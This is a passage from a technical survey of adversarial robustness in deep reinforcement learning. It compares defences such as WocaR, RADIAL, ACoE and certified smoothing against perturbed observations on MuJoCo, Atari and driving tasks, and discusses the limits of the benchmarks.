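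Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and actions are discrete. Each round before that point must add a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist, so the process must end. The proof also requires finitely many observations and nearly optimal replies at every round, and neither condition holds for a robot trained with PPO. Even a grid of 25 cells with four actions has about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies without memory, so the proof gives no useful limit on training time.

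Across five MuJoCo robots, GRAD's average return under gradual attacks was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. It also held up against unrestricted attackers, although it had trained only against gradual ones. In a further test, the new perturbation had to stay close to the average of the last ten:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
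| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better alternative averages 19% here, so some of its advantage may depend on facing the kind of attack it trained against. GRAD also trained for longer, with 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, compared with 2 to 10 million for the ATLA agents. Comparing GRAD with an ATLA agent trained for the same number of steps would show how much the game-solving contributes.

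*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier, 2024) applies the same idea to uncertain dynamics and reports a better trade-off between performance and robustness than earlier methods when conditions change gradually. *TCRL* raises the limit on observation changes during an attack by adding a fraction of the last perturbation's size at each step. If the limit starts at $\epsilon/5$, the fraction is a tenth and the attacker always uses its full budget, the limit reaches $2\epsilon$ after 18 steps, after which the attacker can jump freely within its budget.

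### Who sets the trade-off

Each of these methods has a setting that shifts the balance between natural return and return under attack. ACoE's weight $\lambda$ does the same, as does the choice between greedy and maximin actions that Venkatesh and colleagues studied.

| Setting | Favours natural return | Favours return under attack | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | higher | lower, up to a point | developer, before training |
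| $\lambda$ in ACoE | lower | higher, up to a point | developer, before training |
| Attacker's limits, $\epsilon$ and $\bar{\epsilon}$ | tighter | looser | developer, before training |
| Protected's policies | bold | cautious | developer picks the set, later returns set the weights |
| Test rule for learned Q-values | greedy | maximin | operator, at any time |

Pushing a setting further towards robustness can make the agent worse in both respects, as it did with $\lambda$ on HalfCheetah. On the same robot, setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 gave better results than lower values, which allow harsher attacks. Finding the useful range requires experiments on the task itself.

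The right setting also depends on how often the agent will be attacked, which the developer seldom knows. The operator may have a better idea, but cannot change $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or the training attacker without retraining the agent. A developer could instead train agents at several values of $\alpha$ and let the operator pick one. The maximin rule already gives the operator a similar choice, provided the operator can accept slower decisions, and excess caution when nobody attacks.

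Protected does not require an estimate of how often attacks occur, because it sets the weights from the returns. But this gives the attacker some control over the weights. If the attacker does nothing for several hundred episodes, the weight shifts to Bold. The attacker can then attack when the agent will earn 2, where Cautious would have earned 8. The regret bound still holds over the whole run, but it does not limit the loss in any one episode.

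## How the defences compare under the same attacks

Most of the scores so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and those papers use different agents, attacks and budgets. A fairer ranking requires one team to test all the defences in the same way. Belaire and colleagues attempted this in their 2025 paper on ACoE, with five agents per method and 50 test episodes per agent.

### Four robots and three attacks

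Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then under MAD with a budget of 0.15, PGD with a budget of 0.1, and PA-AD. The paper lists no budget beside the PA-AD results. MAD and PGD choose each false observation separately, while PA-AD plans ahead. A2B and A3B are the two versions of ACoE.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 4,128 / 1,110 / 128 / 167 | 5,002 / 680 / 730 / 427 | 5,794 / 1,491 / −27 / −388 | 5,620 / 1,288 / 1,844 / −121 |
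| RADIAL | 3,737 / 2,401 / 3,070 / 2,288 | 5,251 / 3,895 / 3,480 / 3,703 | 4,724 / 4,008 / 3,911 / 3,441 | 5,841 / 3,210 / 3,821 / 2,567 |
| WocaR | 3,136 / 1,510 / 2,647 / 2,387 | 4,594 / 3,928 / 3,944 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 3,530 / 3,475 / 4,148 | 5,421 / 3,520 / 4,004 / 2,779 |
| RAD | 3,473 / 2,783 / 3,110 / 2,403 | 4,743 / 3,922 / 4,136 / 3,864 | 4,426 / 4,240 / 4,022 / 4,233 | 4,780 / 3,647 / 3,921 / 2,756 |
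| A2B | 3,710 / 3,240 / 3,299 / 2,441 | 4,760 / 4,636 / 4,708 / 3,997 | 5,192 / 4,855 / 4,722 / 4,393 | 5,511 / 3,824 / 4,102 / 2,821 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 3,370 / 3,465 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 5,025 / 5,292 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 4,986 / 5,110 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 4,071 / 4,418 / 3,205 |
| Protected, not adapting | 3,573 / 2,398 / 2,215 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 3,887 / 3,613 / 4,480 | 4,777 / 4,551 / 3,997 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 4,264 / 4,368 / 3,103 |
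| Protected, adapting | 3,652 / 2,512 / 2,221 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 5,148 / 4,720 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,792 / 4,680 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,440 / 4,228 / 4,312 |

RADIAL trains for consistency, and WocaR combines consistency with worst-case values. RADIAL has the higher natural return on every robot except HalfCheetah. Under both MAD and PGD, RADIAL leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and WocaR leads on Walker2d and Ant. Some of these gaps are too small to matter. On Walker2d under MAD, for example, WocaR leads by 33 points, but the standard deviation of its return is 1,305.

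Against PA-AD, WocaR leads on all four robots, by 21% on HalfCheetah and by 4% to 8% on the others. We would expect this if its second critic, which accounts for later attacks, helps against an attacker that plans ahead. However, on HalfCheetah and Hopper, another attack lowered WocaR's return more than PA-AD did. If we judge each agent by its lowest return under the three attacks, RADIAL leads on Hopper by 2,288 to 1,510, and the two are almost level on HalfCheetah. WocaR keeps its lead on Walker2d and Ant.

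RAD, which limits a form of regret, scores within about 2% of WocaR on every robot under PA-AD. A3B does better than both. Among the defences that do not adapt after deployment, it has the highest return in 11 of the 12 attacked tests, and its natural return is at most 9% below PPO's. However, these results come from the paper that introduced A3B. In their paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of a larger comparison because it did not converge within 2 million training steps.

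### Protected with and without adaptation

Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat Protected, with or without adaptation, in every case except Ant. Their results under the MAD and PGD attacks mostly support this, but Protected with adaptation also beats A3B on Walker2d under MAD. On Ant, A3B loses only under MAD.

The statement does not hold for PA-AD. Protected with adaptation beats A3B on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and trails by only 67 points on HalfCheetah, where its standard deviation is 718. Without adaptation, Protected loses to A3B on all four robots, and its return on HalfCheetah is about half of A3B's. If we instead compare the lowest returns under the three attacks, A3B beats Protected with adaptation on every robot except Ant, so the statement holds by that measure.

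Protected may not need the 800 episodes of adaptation that its designers used. After ten episodes, it beat A3B under PA-AD on all four robots, with returns of 3,221 on Hopper, 5,520 on Walker2d, 4,522 on HalfCheetah and 4,186 on Ant. Under MAD, it beat A3B on HalfCheetah and Ant.

The PA-AD comparison is slightly uneven. Each of the other agents faced an attacker trained against it for 500 episodes, whereas Protected, which has several policies, faced a sample of attackers trained against those policies. Protected also uses memory, while the A3B agents in the table see only the current observation. When Belaire and colleagues removed Protected's memory, its natural return on Hopper and Walker2d fell by at least 30%.

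### What pure maximin costs

CARRL applies the maximin rule to an ordinary Q-network, without consistency training. The next table shows Atari scores from the same paper, first without an attack and then under MAD with a stated budget of 0.15.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21 / −20 | 29 / 4 | 1,350 / 680 | 42,970 / 18,309 |
| CARRL | 13 / 11 | 18.5 / 19.1 | 849 / 830 | 26,510 / 24,480 |
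| RADIAL | 21 / 11 | 33.2 / 29 | 1,349 / 997 | 44,501 / 23,119 |
| WocaR | 21 / 18.7 | 31.2 / 19.8 | 1,220 / 1,207 | 44,156 / 25,570 |
| RAD | 21 / 14 | 33.2 / 30 | 1,340 / 1,170 | 42,900 / 29,090 |
| A2B | 21 / 20.1 | 33.2 / 30.1 | 1,350 / 1,230 | 44,050 / 38,205 |
| A3B | 21 / 20.8 | 33.2 / 31 | 1,350 / 1,230 | 44,290 / 41,001 |

In BankHeist, MAD lowers CARRL's score by only 2% and RADIAL's by 26%, but RADIAL still scores higher, with 997 points to CARRL's 830. RADIAL is therefore the better choice there even if every episode is attacked. In RoadRunner, CARRL scores slightly higher than RADIAL under attack but far lower without one, so it is the better choice only if attacks occur in more than 93% of episodes. In Freeway, an agent gets about 21 points by always moving forward, according to Sun and Zheng, and CARRL's scores are lower than that.

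Maximin offers a better trade-off in the simulator where a car merges onto a motorway. CARRL scores 12.6 there with or without MAD, while an undefended agent scores 14.9 without it and 10.2 with it. CARRL therefore has the higher average score if attacks occur in about half of all drives or more. But A3B scores 14.9 in both cases, so even here an agent can be protected without lowering its score when there is no attack.

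These results might reflect loose bounds more than the maximin rule itself, because CARRL has to bound the output of a large image network. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested worst-case training without such bounds by training a policy directly to maximise its return against the strongest attacker they could find. Each cell in the table gives the natural return and then the lowest return under six attacks.

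| Robot (budget) | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

Worst-case training lowered the natural return by 32% to 72%. On Ant, attacks then reduced the agent's return by only 4%, but mainly because its return without attacks was already so low.

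The undefended scores are almost identical to those in the CAR-PPO tests described earlier, which used the same budgets. In those tests, SA-PPO, a pure consistency method, had a higher natural return than this worst-case agent on all four robots. It also had a higher lowest return, the measure that worst-case training tries to maximise, on all but Walker2d.

Li and colleagues blame the search for a policy rather than the objective. They work in the intrinsic SA-MDP, where the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one, so in theory neither objective requires trading ordinary performance for robustness. In practice, both kinds of training move towards a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve but that may be far from the best. The strongest attacker creates many more of these local optima. For example, a robot might have to pass through an unsteady gait to get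 from shuffling to running, and an attacker that knocks it over during that stage would make shuffling look best.

Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so the policy can get past such points. It consistently outperformed the plain worst-case version, which supports their explanation. However, the argument that nothing has to be sacrificed depends on the assumption that attacks never change the best action.

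### How the ranking changes with the budget

Sun and Zheng tested the same defences at attack budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 15/255. Each cell for an attack below gives the average score over ten episodes at each budget, in that order. DP-DQN is their diffusion-based method, shown here in its original, slower version.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, PGD | Pong, PA-AD | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, PGD | Freeway, PA-AD |
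|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 / 21 / −20.8 | 21 / 18.7 / −20 | 30 | 30 / 30 / 0 | 20.1 / 9.5 / 0 |
| WocaR | 21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 19.7 / −21 | 31.2 | 31.2 / 31.4 / 21.6 | 24.9 / 12.3 / 21.6 |
| RADIAL | 21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −19 | 33.4 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 21.6 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.9 / 19.8 / 19.7 | 19.9 / 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 / 29 / 28.9 | 28.6 / 28.3 / 28.8 |

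At the two smaller attack budgets, RADIAL beats DP-DQN in every test. At 15/255, RADIAL loses nearly every point in Pong, while DP-DQN's score barely changes. DP-DQN took about 50 hours to train for Pong, the same as WocaR and 12 hours more than SA-DQN, so its protection mainly slows decisions rather than training.

In Freeway, WocaR unexpectedly scores higher under PA-AD when the attack budget is larger, with 12.3 at 3/255 and 21.6 at 15/255. Sun and Zheng explain that at the larger budget the agent always moves forward, whatever it sees. Attacks on its observations therefore cannot affect it, and its score stays at 21.6 under every attack they tried.

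RADIAL also does much better than WocaR against PA-AD in Freeway, whereas Belaire and colleagues found that WocaR did better on the robots. WocaR's designers had also reported that it did better than RADIAL in RoadRunner and BankHeist. Sun and Zheng suggest that RADIAL may have scored higher in their tests than in WocaR's original paper because they used RADIAL's published networks.

The two sets of Atari results are hard to combine. Belaire and colleagues report that RADIAL scores a perfect 21 in Pong under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Sun and Zheng report that RADIAL scores −21 at only 15/255, so the stated budgets may not be comparable. Belaire and colleagues also report that WocaR scores 19.8 in Freeway under MAD, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and Sun and Zheng give the same figures for a different attack at 3/255.

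### Where consistency is enough

A simple explanation for these results is that consistency training works when perturbations are too small to change the right action, and that larger perturbations require worst-case or belief reasoning. The Atari scores at 1/255 and 3/255 fit the first part well. The grid world should be a good test of the second part, because an error there can change the right action.

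An agent that wanders there until the time limit scores −100. BP-DQN is Sun and Zheng's method for position readings.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.5 | PA-AD, 0.1 | PA-AD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 157 | 128 | −53 | −11 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 46 | −100 | −98 | −68 |
| WocaR | −63 | −100 | −63 | −100 | −63 |
| RADIAL | −100 | −96 | −96 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 172 | 177 |

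The results at a budget of 0.5 fit the explanation. At this budget, a false reading can be off by a whole move. The consistency methods fail, while BP-DQN succeeds, but only when it uses both its belief about the true position and the maximin rule.

At an error of 0.1, SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL all score far below the undefended agent, even when nobody attacks. These results are harder to explain, because an error this size is a fifth of one move and seldom changes the right action, so consistency training should work. Sun and Zheng suggest two causes: loose bounds on the network's output, and a mismatch between training on true states and acting on altered ones. The mismatch cannot explain the low scores when nobody attacks, because the agent then sees true states in both training and testing. Loose bounds are more plausible, since they could make the penalty treat harmless observations as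 dangerous.

Pong contradicts the explanation in a different way. Even at 15/255, pixel noise does not move the ball or the paddle, so the right action stays the same. SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL fail because their networks misread the noisy screens. Worst-case reasoning does not solve this either. The earlier test of DP-DQN's parts showed that nearly all of its protection in Pong comes from removing noise from the screen.

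The highway driving results also fit the theory poorly. In the ACoE paper's tests under MAD at 0.15, an undefended agent scores 13.6, compared with 2.4 for RADIAL, 4.9 for CARRL and 6.2 for WocaR. If consistency failed there because nearby positions need different actions, CARRL and WocaR should have scored higher than the undefended agent. RAD scores 20.6 and A3B scores 23.2, perhaps because their penalties on reward differences keep the car farther from other cars.

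On this evidence, consistency training is usually enough against faint noise on a game screen if the attack budget at test time is close to the one used in training. When errors in the readings can be large enough to change which action is right, narrowing down the true state helps a great deal, but worst-case training by itself often does not.

### Attackers that plan ahead

In 2026, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers, split between PA-AD, Robust Sarsa and the kind of attacker that ATLA uses. The attack budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. In the paper on importance sampling, they tested each method without an added consistency penalty, to isolate the method's own contribution. In the paper on the unified view, they added the penalty to RADIAL and WocaR. Each cell gives the natural return and the lowest return under the three types of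 attack.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA, no memory or penalty | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA, no penalty | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR, no penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
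| RADIAL with self-adjusting penalty | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

The WocaR rows suggest that WocaR's lead over RADIAL in the ACoE paper depends on its consistency penalty. WocaR's lowest return is above RADIAL's on all three robots with the penalty, but below it on all three without. Worst-case values seem to help against attackers that plan ahead only when the agent is also hard to fool at each step. The penalty matters more here than in the WocaR paper's Hopper results, where WocaR without the penalty still beat ATLA and PA-ATLA. Here it does slightly worse than both.

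The penalty reduces WocaR's natural return on Walker2d by a quarter but raises the lowest return from 185 to 4,444. The gain is much smaller on Hopper, where every method loses more than a third of its return.

Advis, which Andam and colleagues introduced, takes account of repeated attacks without training an attacker or a second critic. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary runs, a technique called importance sampling. For each action $a_k$ in a stretch of experience, it uses bounds on the network's output to find the probability $\pi^{wc}$ that an attack could leave that action with. The weight of the stretch is

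$$\prod_k \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that collected the experience. If an attack could halve the probability of each of two good actions in a row, the weight is a quarter. The policy can raise the estimated return by making its good actions harder to dislodge, especially where several of them have to follow one another.

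Without any added penalty, Advis's lowest return is higher than that of the other five methods on every robot. On HalfCheetah, with batches of similar size, Advis trained in 1.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for SA-PPO, 2.5 for WocaR and 4.6 for PA-ATLA. But combinations that include the consistency penalty do much better on Walker2d.

The ranking on Walker2d also depends on how many attackers we average over. Advis beats SA-PPO when the average covers the most damaging 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-PPO is ahead for larger shares, up to the 10% that the study examined. A designer who expects ordinary attackers could reasonably choose a different agent from one who fears the single strongest attacker.

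How an attacker learns can matter as much as whether it plans ahead. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked a defended Walker2d agent, Robust-PPO, whose natural return was 4,323. Its return was 4,305 under MAD and 3,967 under a PA-AD attacker trained with PPO, but only 281 under a PA-AD attacker trained with soft actor-critic. Both PA-AD attackers plan ahead, so the difference between them must come from how well each one learned. On Hopper, the PPO-trained attacker was the stronger one, reducing the return to 2,188, compared with 3,278 for the attacker trained with soft actor-critic. A high score against one long-horizon attacker is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withstand another.

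### Filtering the observations instead

Another 2026 comparison, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön), left the agents' training unchanged and filtered their observations before the policy saw them. Its results for 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter cannot be used to rank the training objectives, but they show how much a filter can reduce performance.

The agents had learned to land a spacecraft or drive on a highway. Mohan and colleagues averaged each agent's return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the return without an attack or filter, so a score of 1 means no loss. In the landing task, a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack reduced a soft actor-critic agent's score to 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75, probably by cancelling part of the false signal.

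On the highway, the same filter did far more harm than the attack. A soft actor-critic agent scored 1.00 under PGD without the filter and 0.53 with it. A car that averages its last three observations reacts late to traffic, even without an attack. The attack was also mild, because the budget for this agent limited the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. A perturbation with norm 0.05, spread evenly over 25 inputs, changes each input by only 0.01.

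A filter that replaced suspicious observations with the last one it had accepted did even worse. For a DQN agent in the landing task, it lowered the score under a one-step gradient attack from 0.79 to −2.02. Mohan and colleagues describe smoothing as consistently strong, but their highway results show that its performance depends on the task.

The PPO agent on the highway scored 1.000 under every combination of attack and filter. It may have acted the same way whatever it observed, like the Freeway agent that always moved forward.

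## How far the measured robustness can be trusted

The attacker in an experiment is only one of those the budget permits, so it cannot push a policy's expected return below the worst-case value:

$$\underline{V}_\pi(s) = \min_{\nu} V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \le V_{\pi\circ\nu_{\mathrm{test}}}(s).$$

The expected return under a tested attack is an upper bound on the worst-case value, and a stronger attack may lower that bound. Nakanishi and colleagues tested a defended Walker2d agent that would have looked safe if they had used only the PA-AD attacker trained with PPO.

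Sampling error can instead make scores too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to fall below its true value. If the 2,328 attackers that Andam and colleagues used had all been equally strong, chance would have put the lowest average about 3.5 standard errors below the true value. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on fresh episodes removes this bias.

An attack that raises an agent's return must be weak, even if no stronger attack is available for comparison, because the attacker could have left the observations unchanged. In RoAd-RL, a PPO agent in the spacecraft landing task scored 28% to 47% higher under attack than without one. Mohan and colleagues explain that the agent was poorly trained and that small disturbances sometimes helped it. In the same task, ten-step PGD did less damage to a DQN agent than a one-step attack. Each PGD step covered a tenth of the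 budget, so PGD could reach the edge of the perturbation set only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

### Comparisons that mislead

A defence can look strong because the attack ignores it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ARB4WM*, using agents that learn a world model (an internal model of how their surroundings change) from camera images. They filtered the images before the agent saw them. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most lost return when the attack ignored the filter, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attack took the filter into account. RoAd-RL runs only the easier test, because its attacks have access to the agent's policy but not to the defence. The same problem affects defences inside the agent, as tests of the belief-set agent showed when attackers could see its belief set.

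Differences in attack budgets are another source of error. CAR-DQN's published Atari scores stop at 5/255, or about 0.02, while Belaire and colleagues state a budget of 0.1 for PGD, so a table combining the two sets of scores would compare attacks whose stated sizes differ by a factor of five. Attacks with the same budget can also differ. RoAd-RL limits the change to each input separately for agents with discrete actions, but limits the overall length of the change for agents with continuous ones. With the lander's eight inputs, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of length up to 0.14 for the DQN agent but only 0.05 for the soft actor-critic agent. The soft actor-critic agent still lost more under PGD, so the reported gap probably understates the difference between them.

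Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 test episodes on six trained agents, one for each combination of algorithm and task. That many episodes can measure each agent precisely, but they cannot show whether training it again would give a similar result. The CAR-PPO evaluation, by contrast, used 17 trained agents for each method.

A comparison also depends on whether the baseline runs as its designers intended. Belaire and colleagues tested Protected both with and without its adaptation. On HalfCheetah under PA-AD, the adapting version nearly tied with their own method, A3B. If they had tested only the version without adaptation, A3B would have appeared to have a large lead.

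Researchers who test their own method also have more reason to tune it than to tune the baselines, even when they aren't being unfair. CAR-PPO, for example, was tuned separately for each robot, and few teams would do that for a baseline.

### Changes to the whole image

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, by Ezgi Korkmaz, tests changes to the screen that can be made without knowing the agent's policy. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees cut an undefended agent's score to 2, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction cut the score to 13. An attack computed from the agent's own network cut the score to 15.

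Korkmaz's results are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that defended agents are more fragile than undefended ones. Korkmaz first chose image changes strong enough to defeat undefended agents, then applied the same changes to SA-DQN and RADIAL in two games. Nearly every agent lost at least 80% of the points it could lose. The exception was SA-DQN in BankHeist, which lost almost nothing when the screen was blurred.

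The evidence against the defences comes from varying the strength of the changes to the image. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made a defended agent's performance collapse but barely affected an undefended one. Korkmaz suggests that the defences mainly protect against fine-grained noise, while changes in brightness or perspective affect the coarser structure of the image. This is plausible, but no agent in the study was trained against coarse changes to test it.

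SHIFT, an attack by Sun and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary runs to generate a plausible next screen from the preceding ones. During an attack, it steers the model towards screens that make the agent choose a low-valued action, while a second network steers it away from screens that look unrealistic. In a driving example, one version removes only the pedestrian from the true scene. Another shows a whole false sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing.

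Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT defeats all known defences and cuts returns by more than 50% in various environments. They argue that earlier defences, including those that remove noise with diffusion models, did well because the attacks rarely changed an image's meaning. For example, even with a budget of 15/255, PGD did not change where the pedestrians appeared. Remembering earlier observations also helps less against SHIFT, because each false image plausibly follows the one before it.

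However, even a well-designed defence can suffer a large loss under such an attack. If an occupied crossing and an empty one can produce the same images, no policy that relies on those images can drive normally at empty crossings and also brake for every hidden pedestrian. The attack therefore lowers the best achievable return too, and raising it requires adding another sensor or permanently slowing the car.

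### What a certificate proves

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on the worst-case value. A certificate provides a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about that value.

The action certificates described earlier each cover one observation, and they do not show that the certified action is good. A return certificate proves that the expected return over a whole run stays above some figure, even if the attacker changes some of the actions.

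One way to obtain either is randomised smoothing, in which the agent adds its own random noise to each observation before acting:

$$\tilde{\pi}(s) = \pi(s + \Delta), \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If an attacker shifts the observation by much less than $\sigma$, the noisy observations with and without the shift have nearly the same distribution, so the agent's behaviour must be nearly the same too, whatever network it uses.

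Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify actions by averaging each action's value over noisy copies of the observation. With the two highest averages scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $q_1$ and $q_2$, the preferred action cannot change unless the attacker moves the observation by more than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, the certified distance is $0.29\,\sigma$. To certify the return, CROP can follow every sequence of actions that an attack might provoke, which gives an absolute lower bound but becomes expensive when many actions lack certificates. It can also add noise throughout the run and bound the mean or a chosen percentile of the return.

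Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the whole-run approach. Suppose noisy runs without an attack reach a return of at least $x$ with probability $p$. If the attacker's changes over the run have a total length of at most $B$, runs under attack reach $x$ with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

An agent that reaches 200 points in 90% of noisy runs is thus guaranteed to reach them in at least 61% of attacked runs if $B$ equals $\sigma$, and in at least 24% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$. Repeating the calculation for every value of $x$ gives a lower bound on the expected return.

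The total length $B$ covers the whole run, whereas the attacks in earlier sections have a fresh budget at every step. A CartPole run has 500 steps with four readings each, so changing every reading by 0.05 gives a total length of $0.05\sqrt{2000}$, or about 2.2. With $\sigma = 0.2$, this is 11 times $\sigma$, so the guarantee is practically zero. Raising $\sigma$ to 2.2 would restore the 61% figure in the formula, but the agent could not balance the pole even without an attack, because the noise would be ten times the angle at which the pole counts as fallen.

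*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean return directly instead of using thresholds. It reports higher certified bounds and less computation than earlier methods, and covers other ways of measuring the size of an attack.

### Certifying a risk-averse objective

A bound on the mean can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to an objective that penalises variation in the return $G$:

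$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \beta < 0.$$

If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean is 0.5, but its value at $\beta = -0.6$ is about 0.43.

The certificate replaces the attacker's options with a larger set that is easier to search. This set contains every distribution over runs that is close enough to the unattacked one, including all those the attacker can produce. Finding the worst member reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which the method solves using sampled runs. The method then subtracts an allowance for sampling error so that the bound holds with at least 99% probability.

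The derivation by Li, Panda and Xiang assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which alone would not cover an agent under constant attack. However, Kumar, Levine and Feizi prove that a bound for a fixed total perturbation length only has to consider an attacker who uses the entire budget at the first step. Their proof limits how far the whole distribution of returns can shift, so it should extend to this objective, although Li, Panda and Xiang do not prove that it does.

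In tests on landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine, risk-averse training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even when the certificate concerned the plain mean. In the landing task, the bound rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A possible reason, seen in the repair task, is that a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small misreading of a badly worn machine is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution, however, leads to needless repairs.

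The study ran no attacks for comparison, so nobody knows how tight these bounds are. For the landing task, it used noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ and total budgets $B$ of up to 1. The paper gives the distance between the attacked and unattacked distributions of the first observation as $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$, which means they overlap by less than 5% once the budget reaches 0.2. Beyond that point, a certificate can guarantee little more than the worst return that occurs under the noise alone.

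### What the 2026 benchmarks standardise

RoAd-RL gives every policy, attack, defence and score a common interface, so a researcher can swap one without rewriting the others. It also fixes the random seeds and the list of budgets, which makes results easier to reproduce. It does not yet include certificates, attackers without access to the network, or agents trained for robustness. Mohan and colleagues plan to add all three.

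Its main score is a ratio to the agent's normal return, so it becomes unstable when that return is close to zero. For the weak PPO lander, two filters scored between −11.7 and −16.7, values that reflect the small denominator more than the filters' performance.

ARB4WM covers four agents from the Dreamer family of world models, 20 simulated control tasks and five attack objectives. One objective changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, as MAD does. The others make the policy more random, lower the agent's estimate of the state's value, distort its internal state, or make its predictions conflict with its observations.

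Zhang, Tan and colleagues recorded which objective did the most damage in each of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the value estimate was worst in 32 cases, making the policy more random in 28, and the MAD-like objective in only 12. A benchmark that relied on MAD alone would have missed the strongest of these attacks in 85% of cases. Value attacks still aren't the right default everywhere, since a similar attack did no harm to the SA-PPO Hopper agent tested in 2020.

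The benchmark also varies the timing of the attack. On four tasks, the agent R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.77 when it altered every second frame, and 0.94 when it altered every fourth. The score was 0.75 when the attack covered only the first half of a run and 0.81 when it covered only the second. Zhang, Tan and colleagues take the lower first-half score as a sign that early errors persist in the agent's memory. But an agent without memory might show the same pattern, because an early mistake has more time to reduce the return.

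An attacker may not need access to the agent. On one task, attacks computed on one Dreamer agent also did serious damage to the other three. None of the agents in the ARB4WM benchmark was trained against attacks, so its results cannot be used to rank the objectives used in such training.

### From attackers to ordinary sensor faults

A policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its expected return under any sensor errors within the budget, including ordinary ones. Its score under a tested attack is not, because other errors within the budget could lower the return further. A real fault may also exceed the budget, in which case the worst-case bound no longer applies.

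Random errors usually do less harm than deliberate ones. On the ten DeepMind Control tasks in ARB4WM, R2-Dreamer scored 0.82 under random noise and 0.35 under the value attack. But training against an attacker does not guarantee resistance to noise. The PA-ATLA Hopper agent was trained this way and was not robust even to mild random changes.

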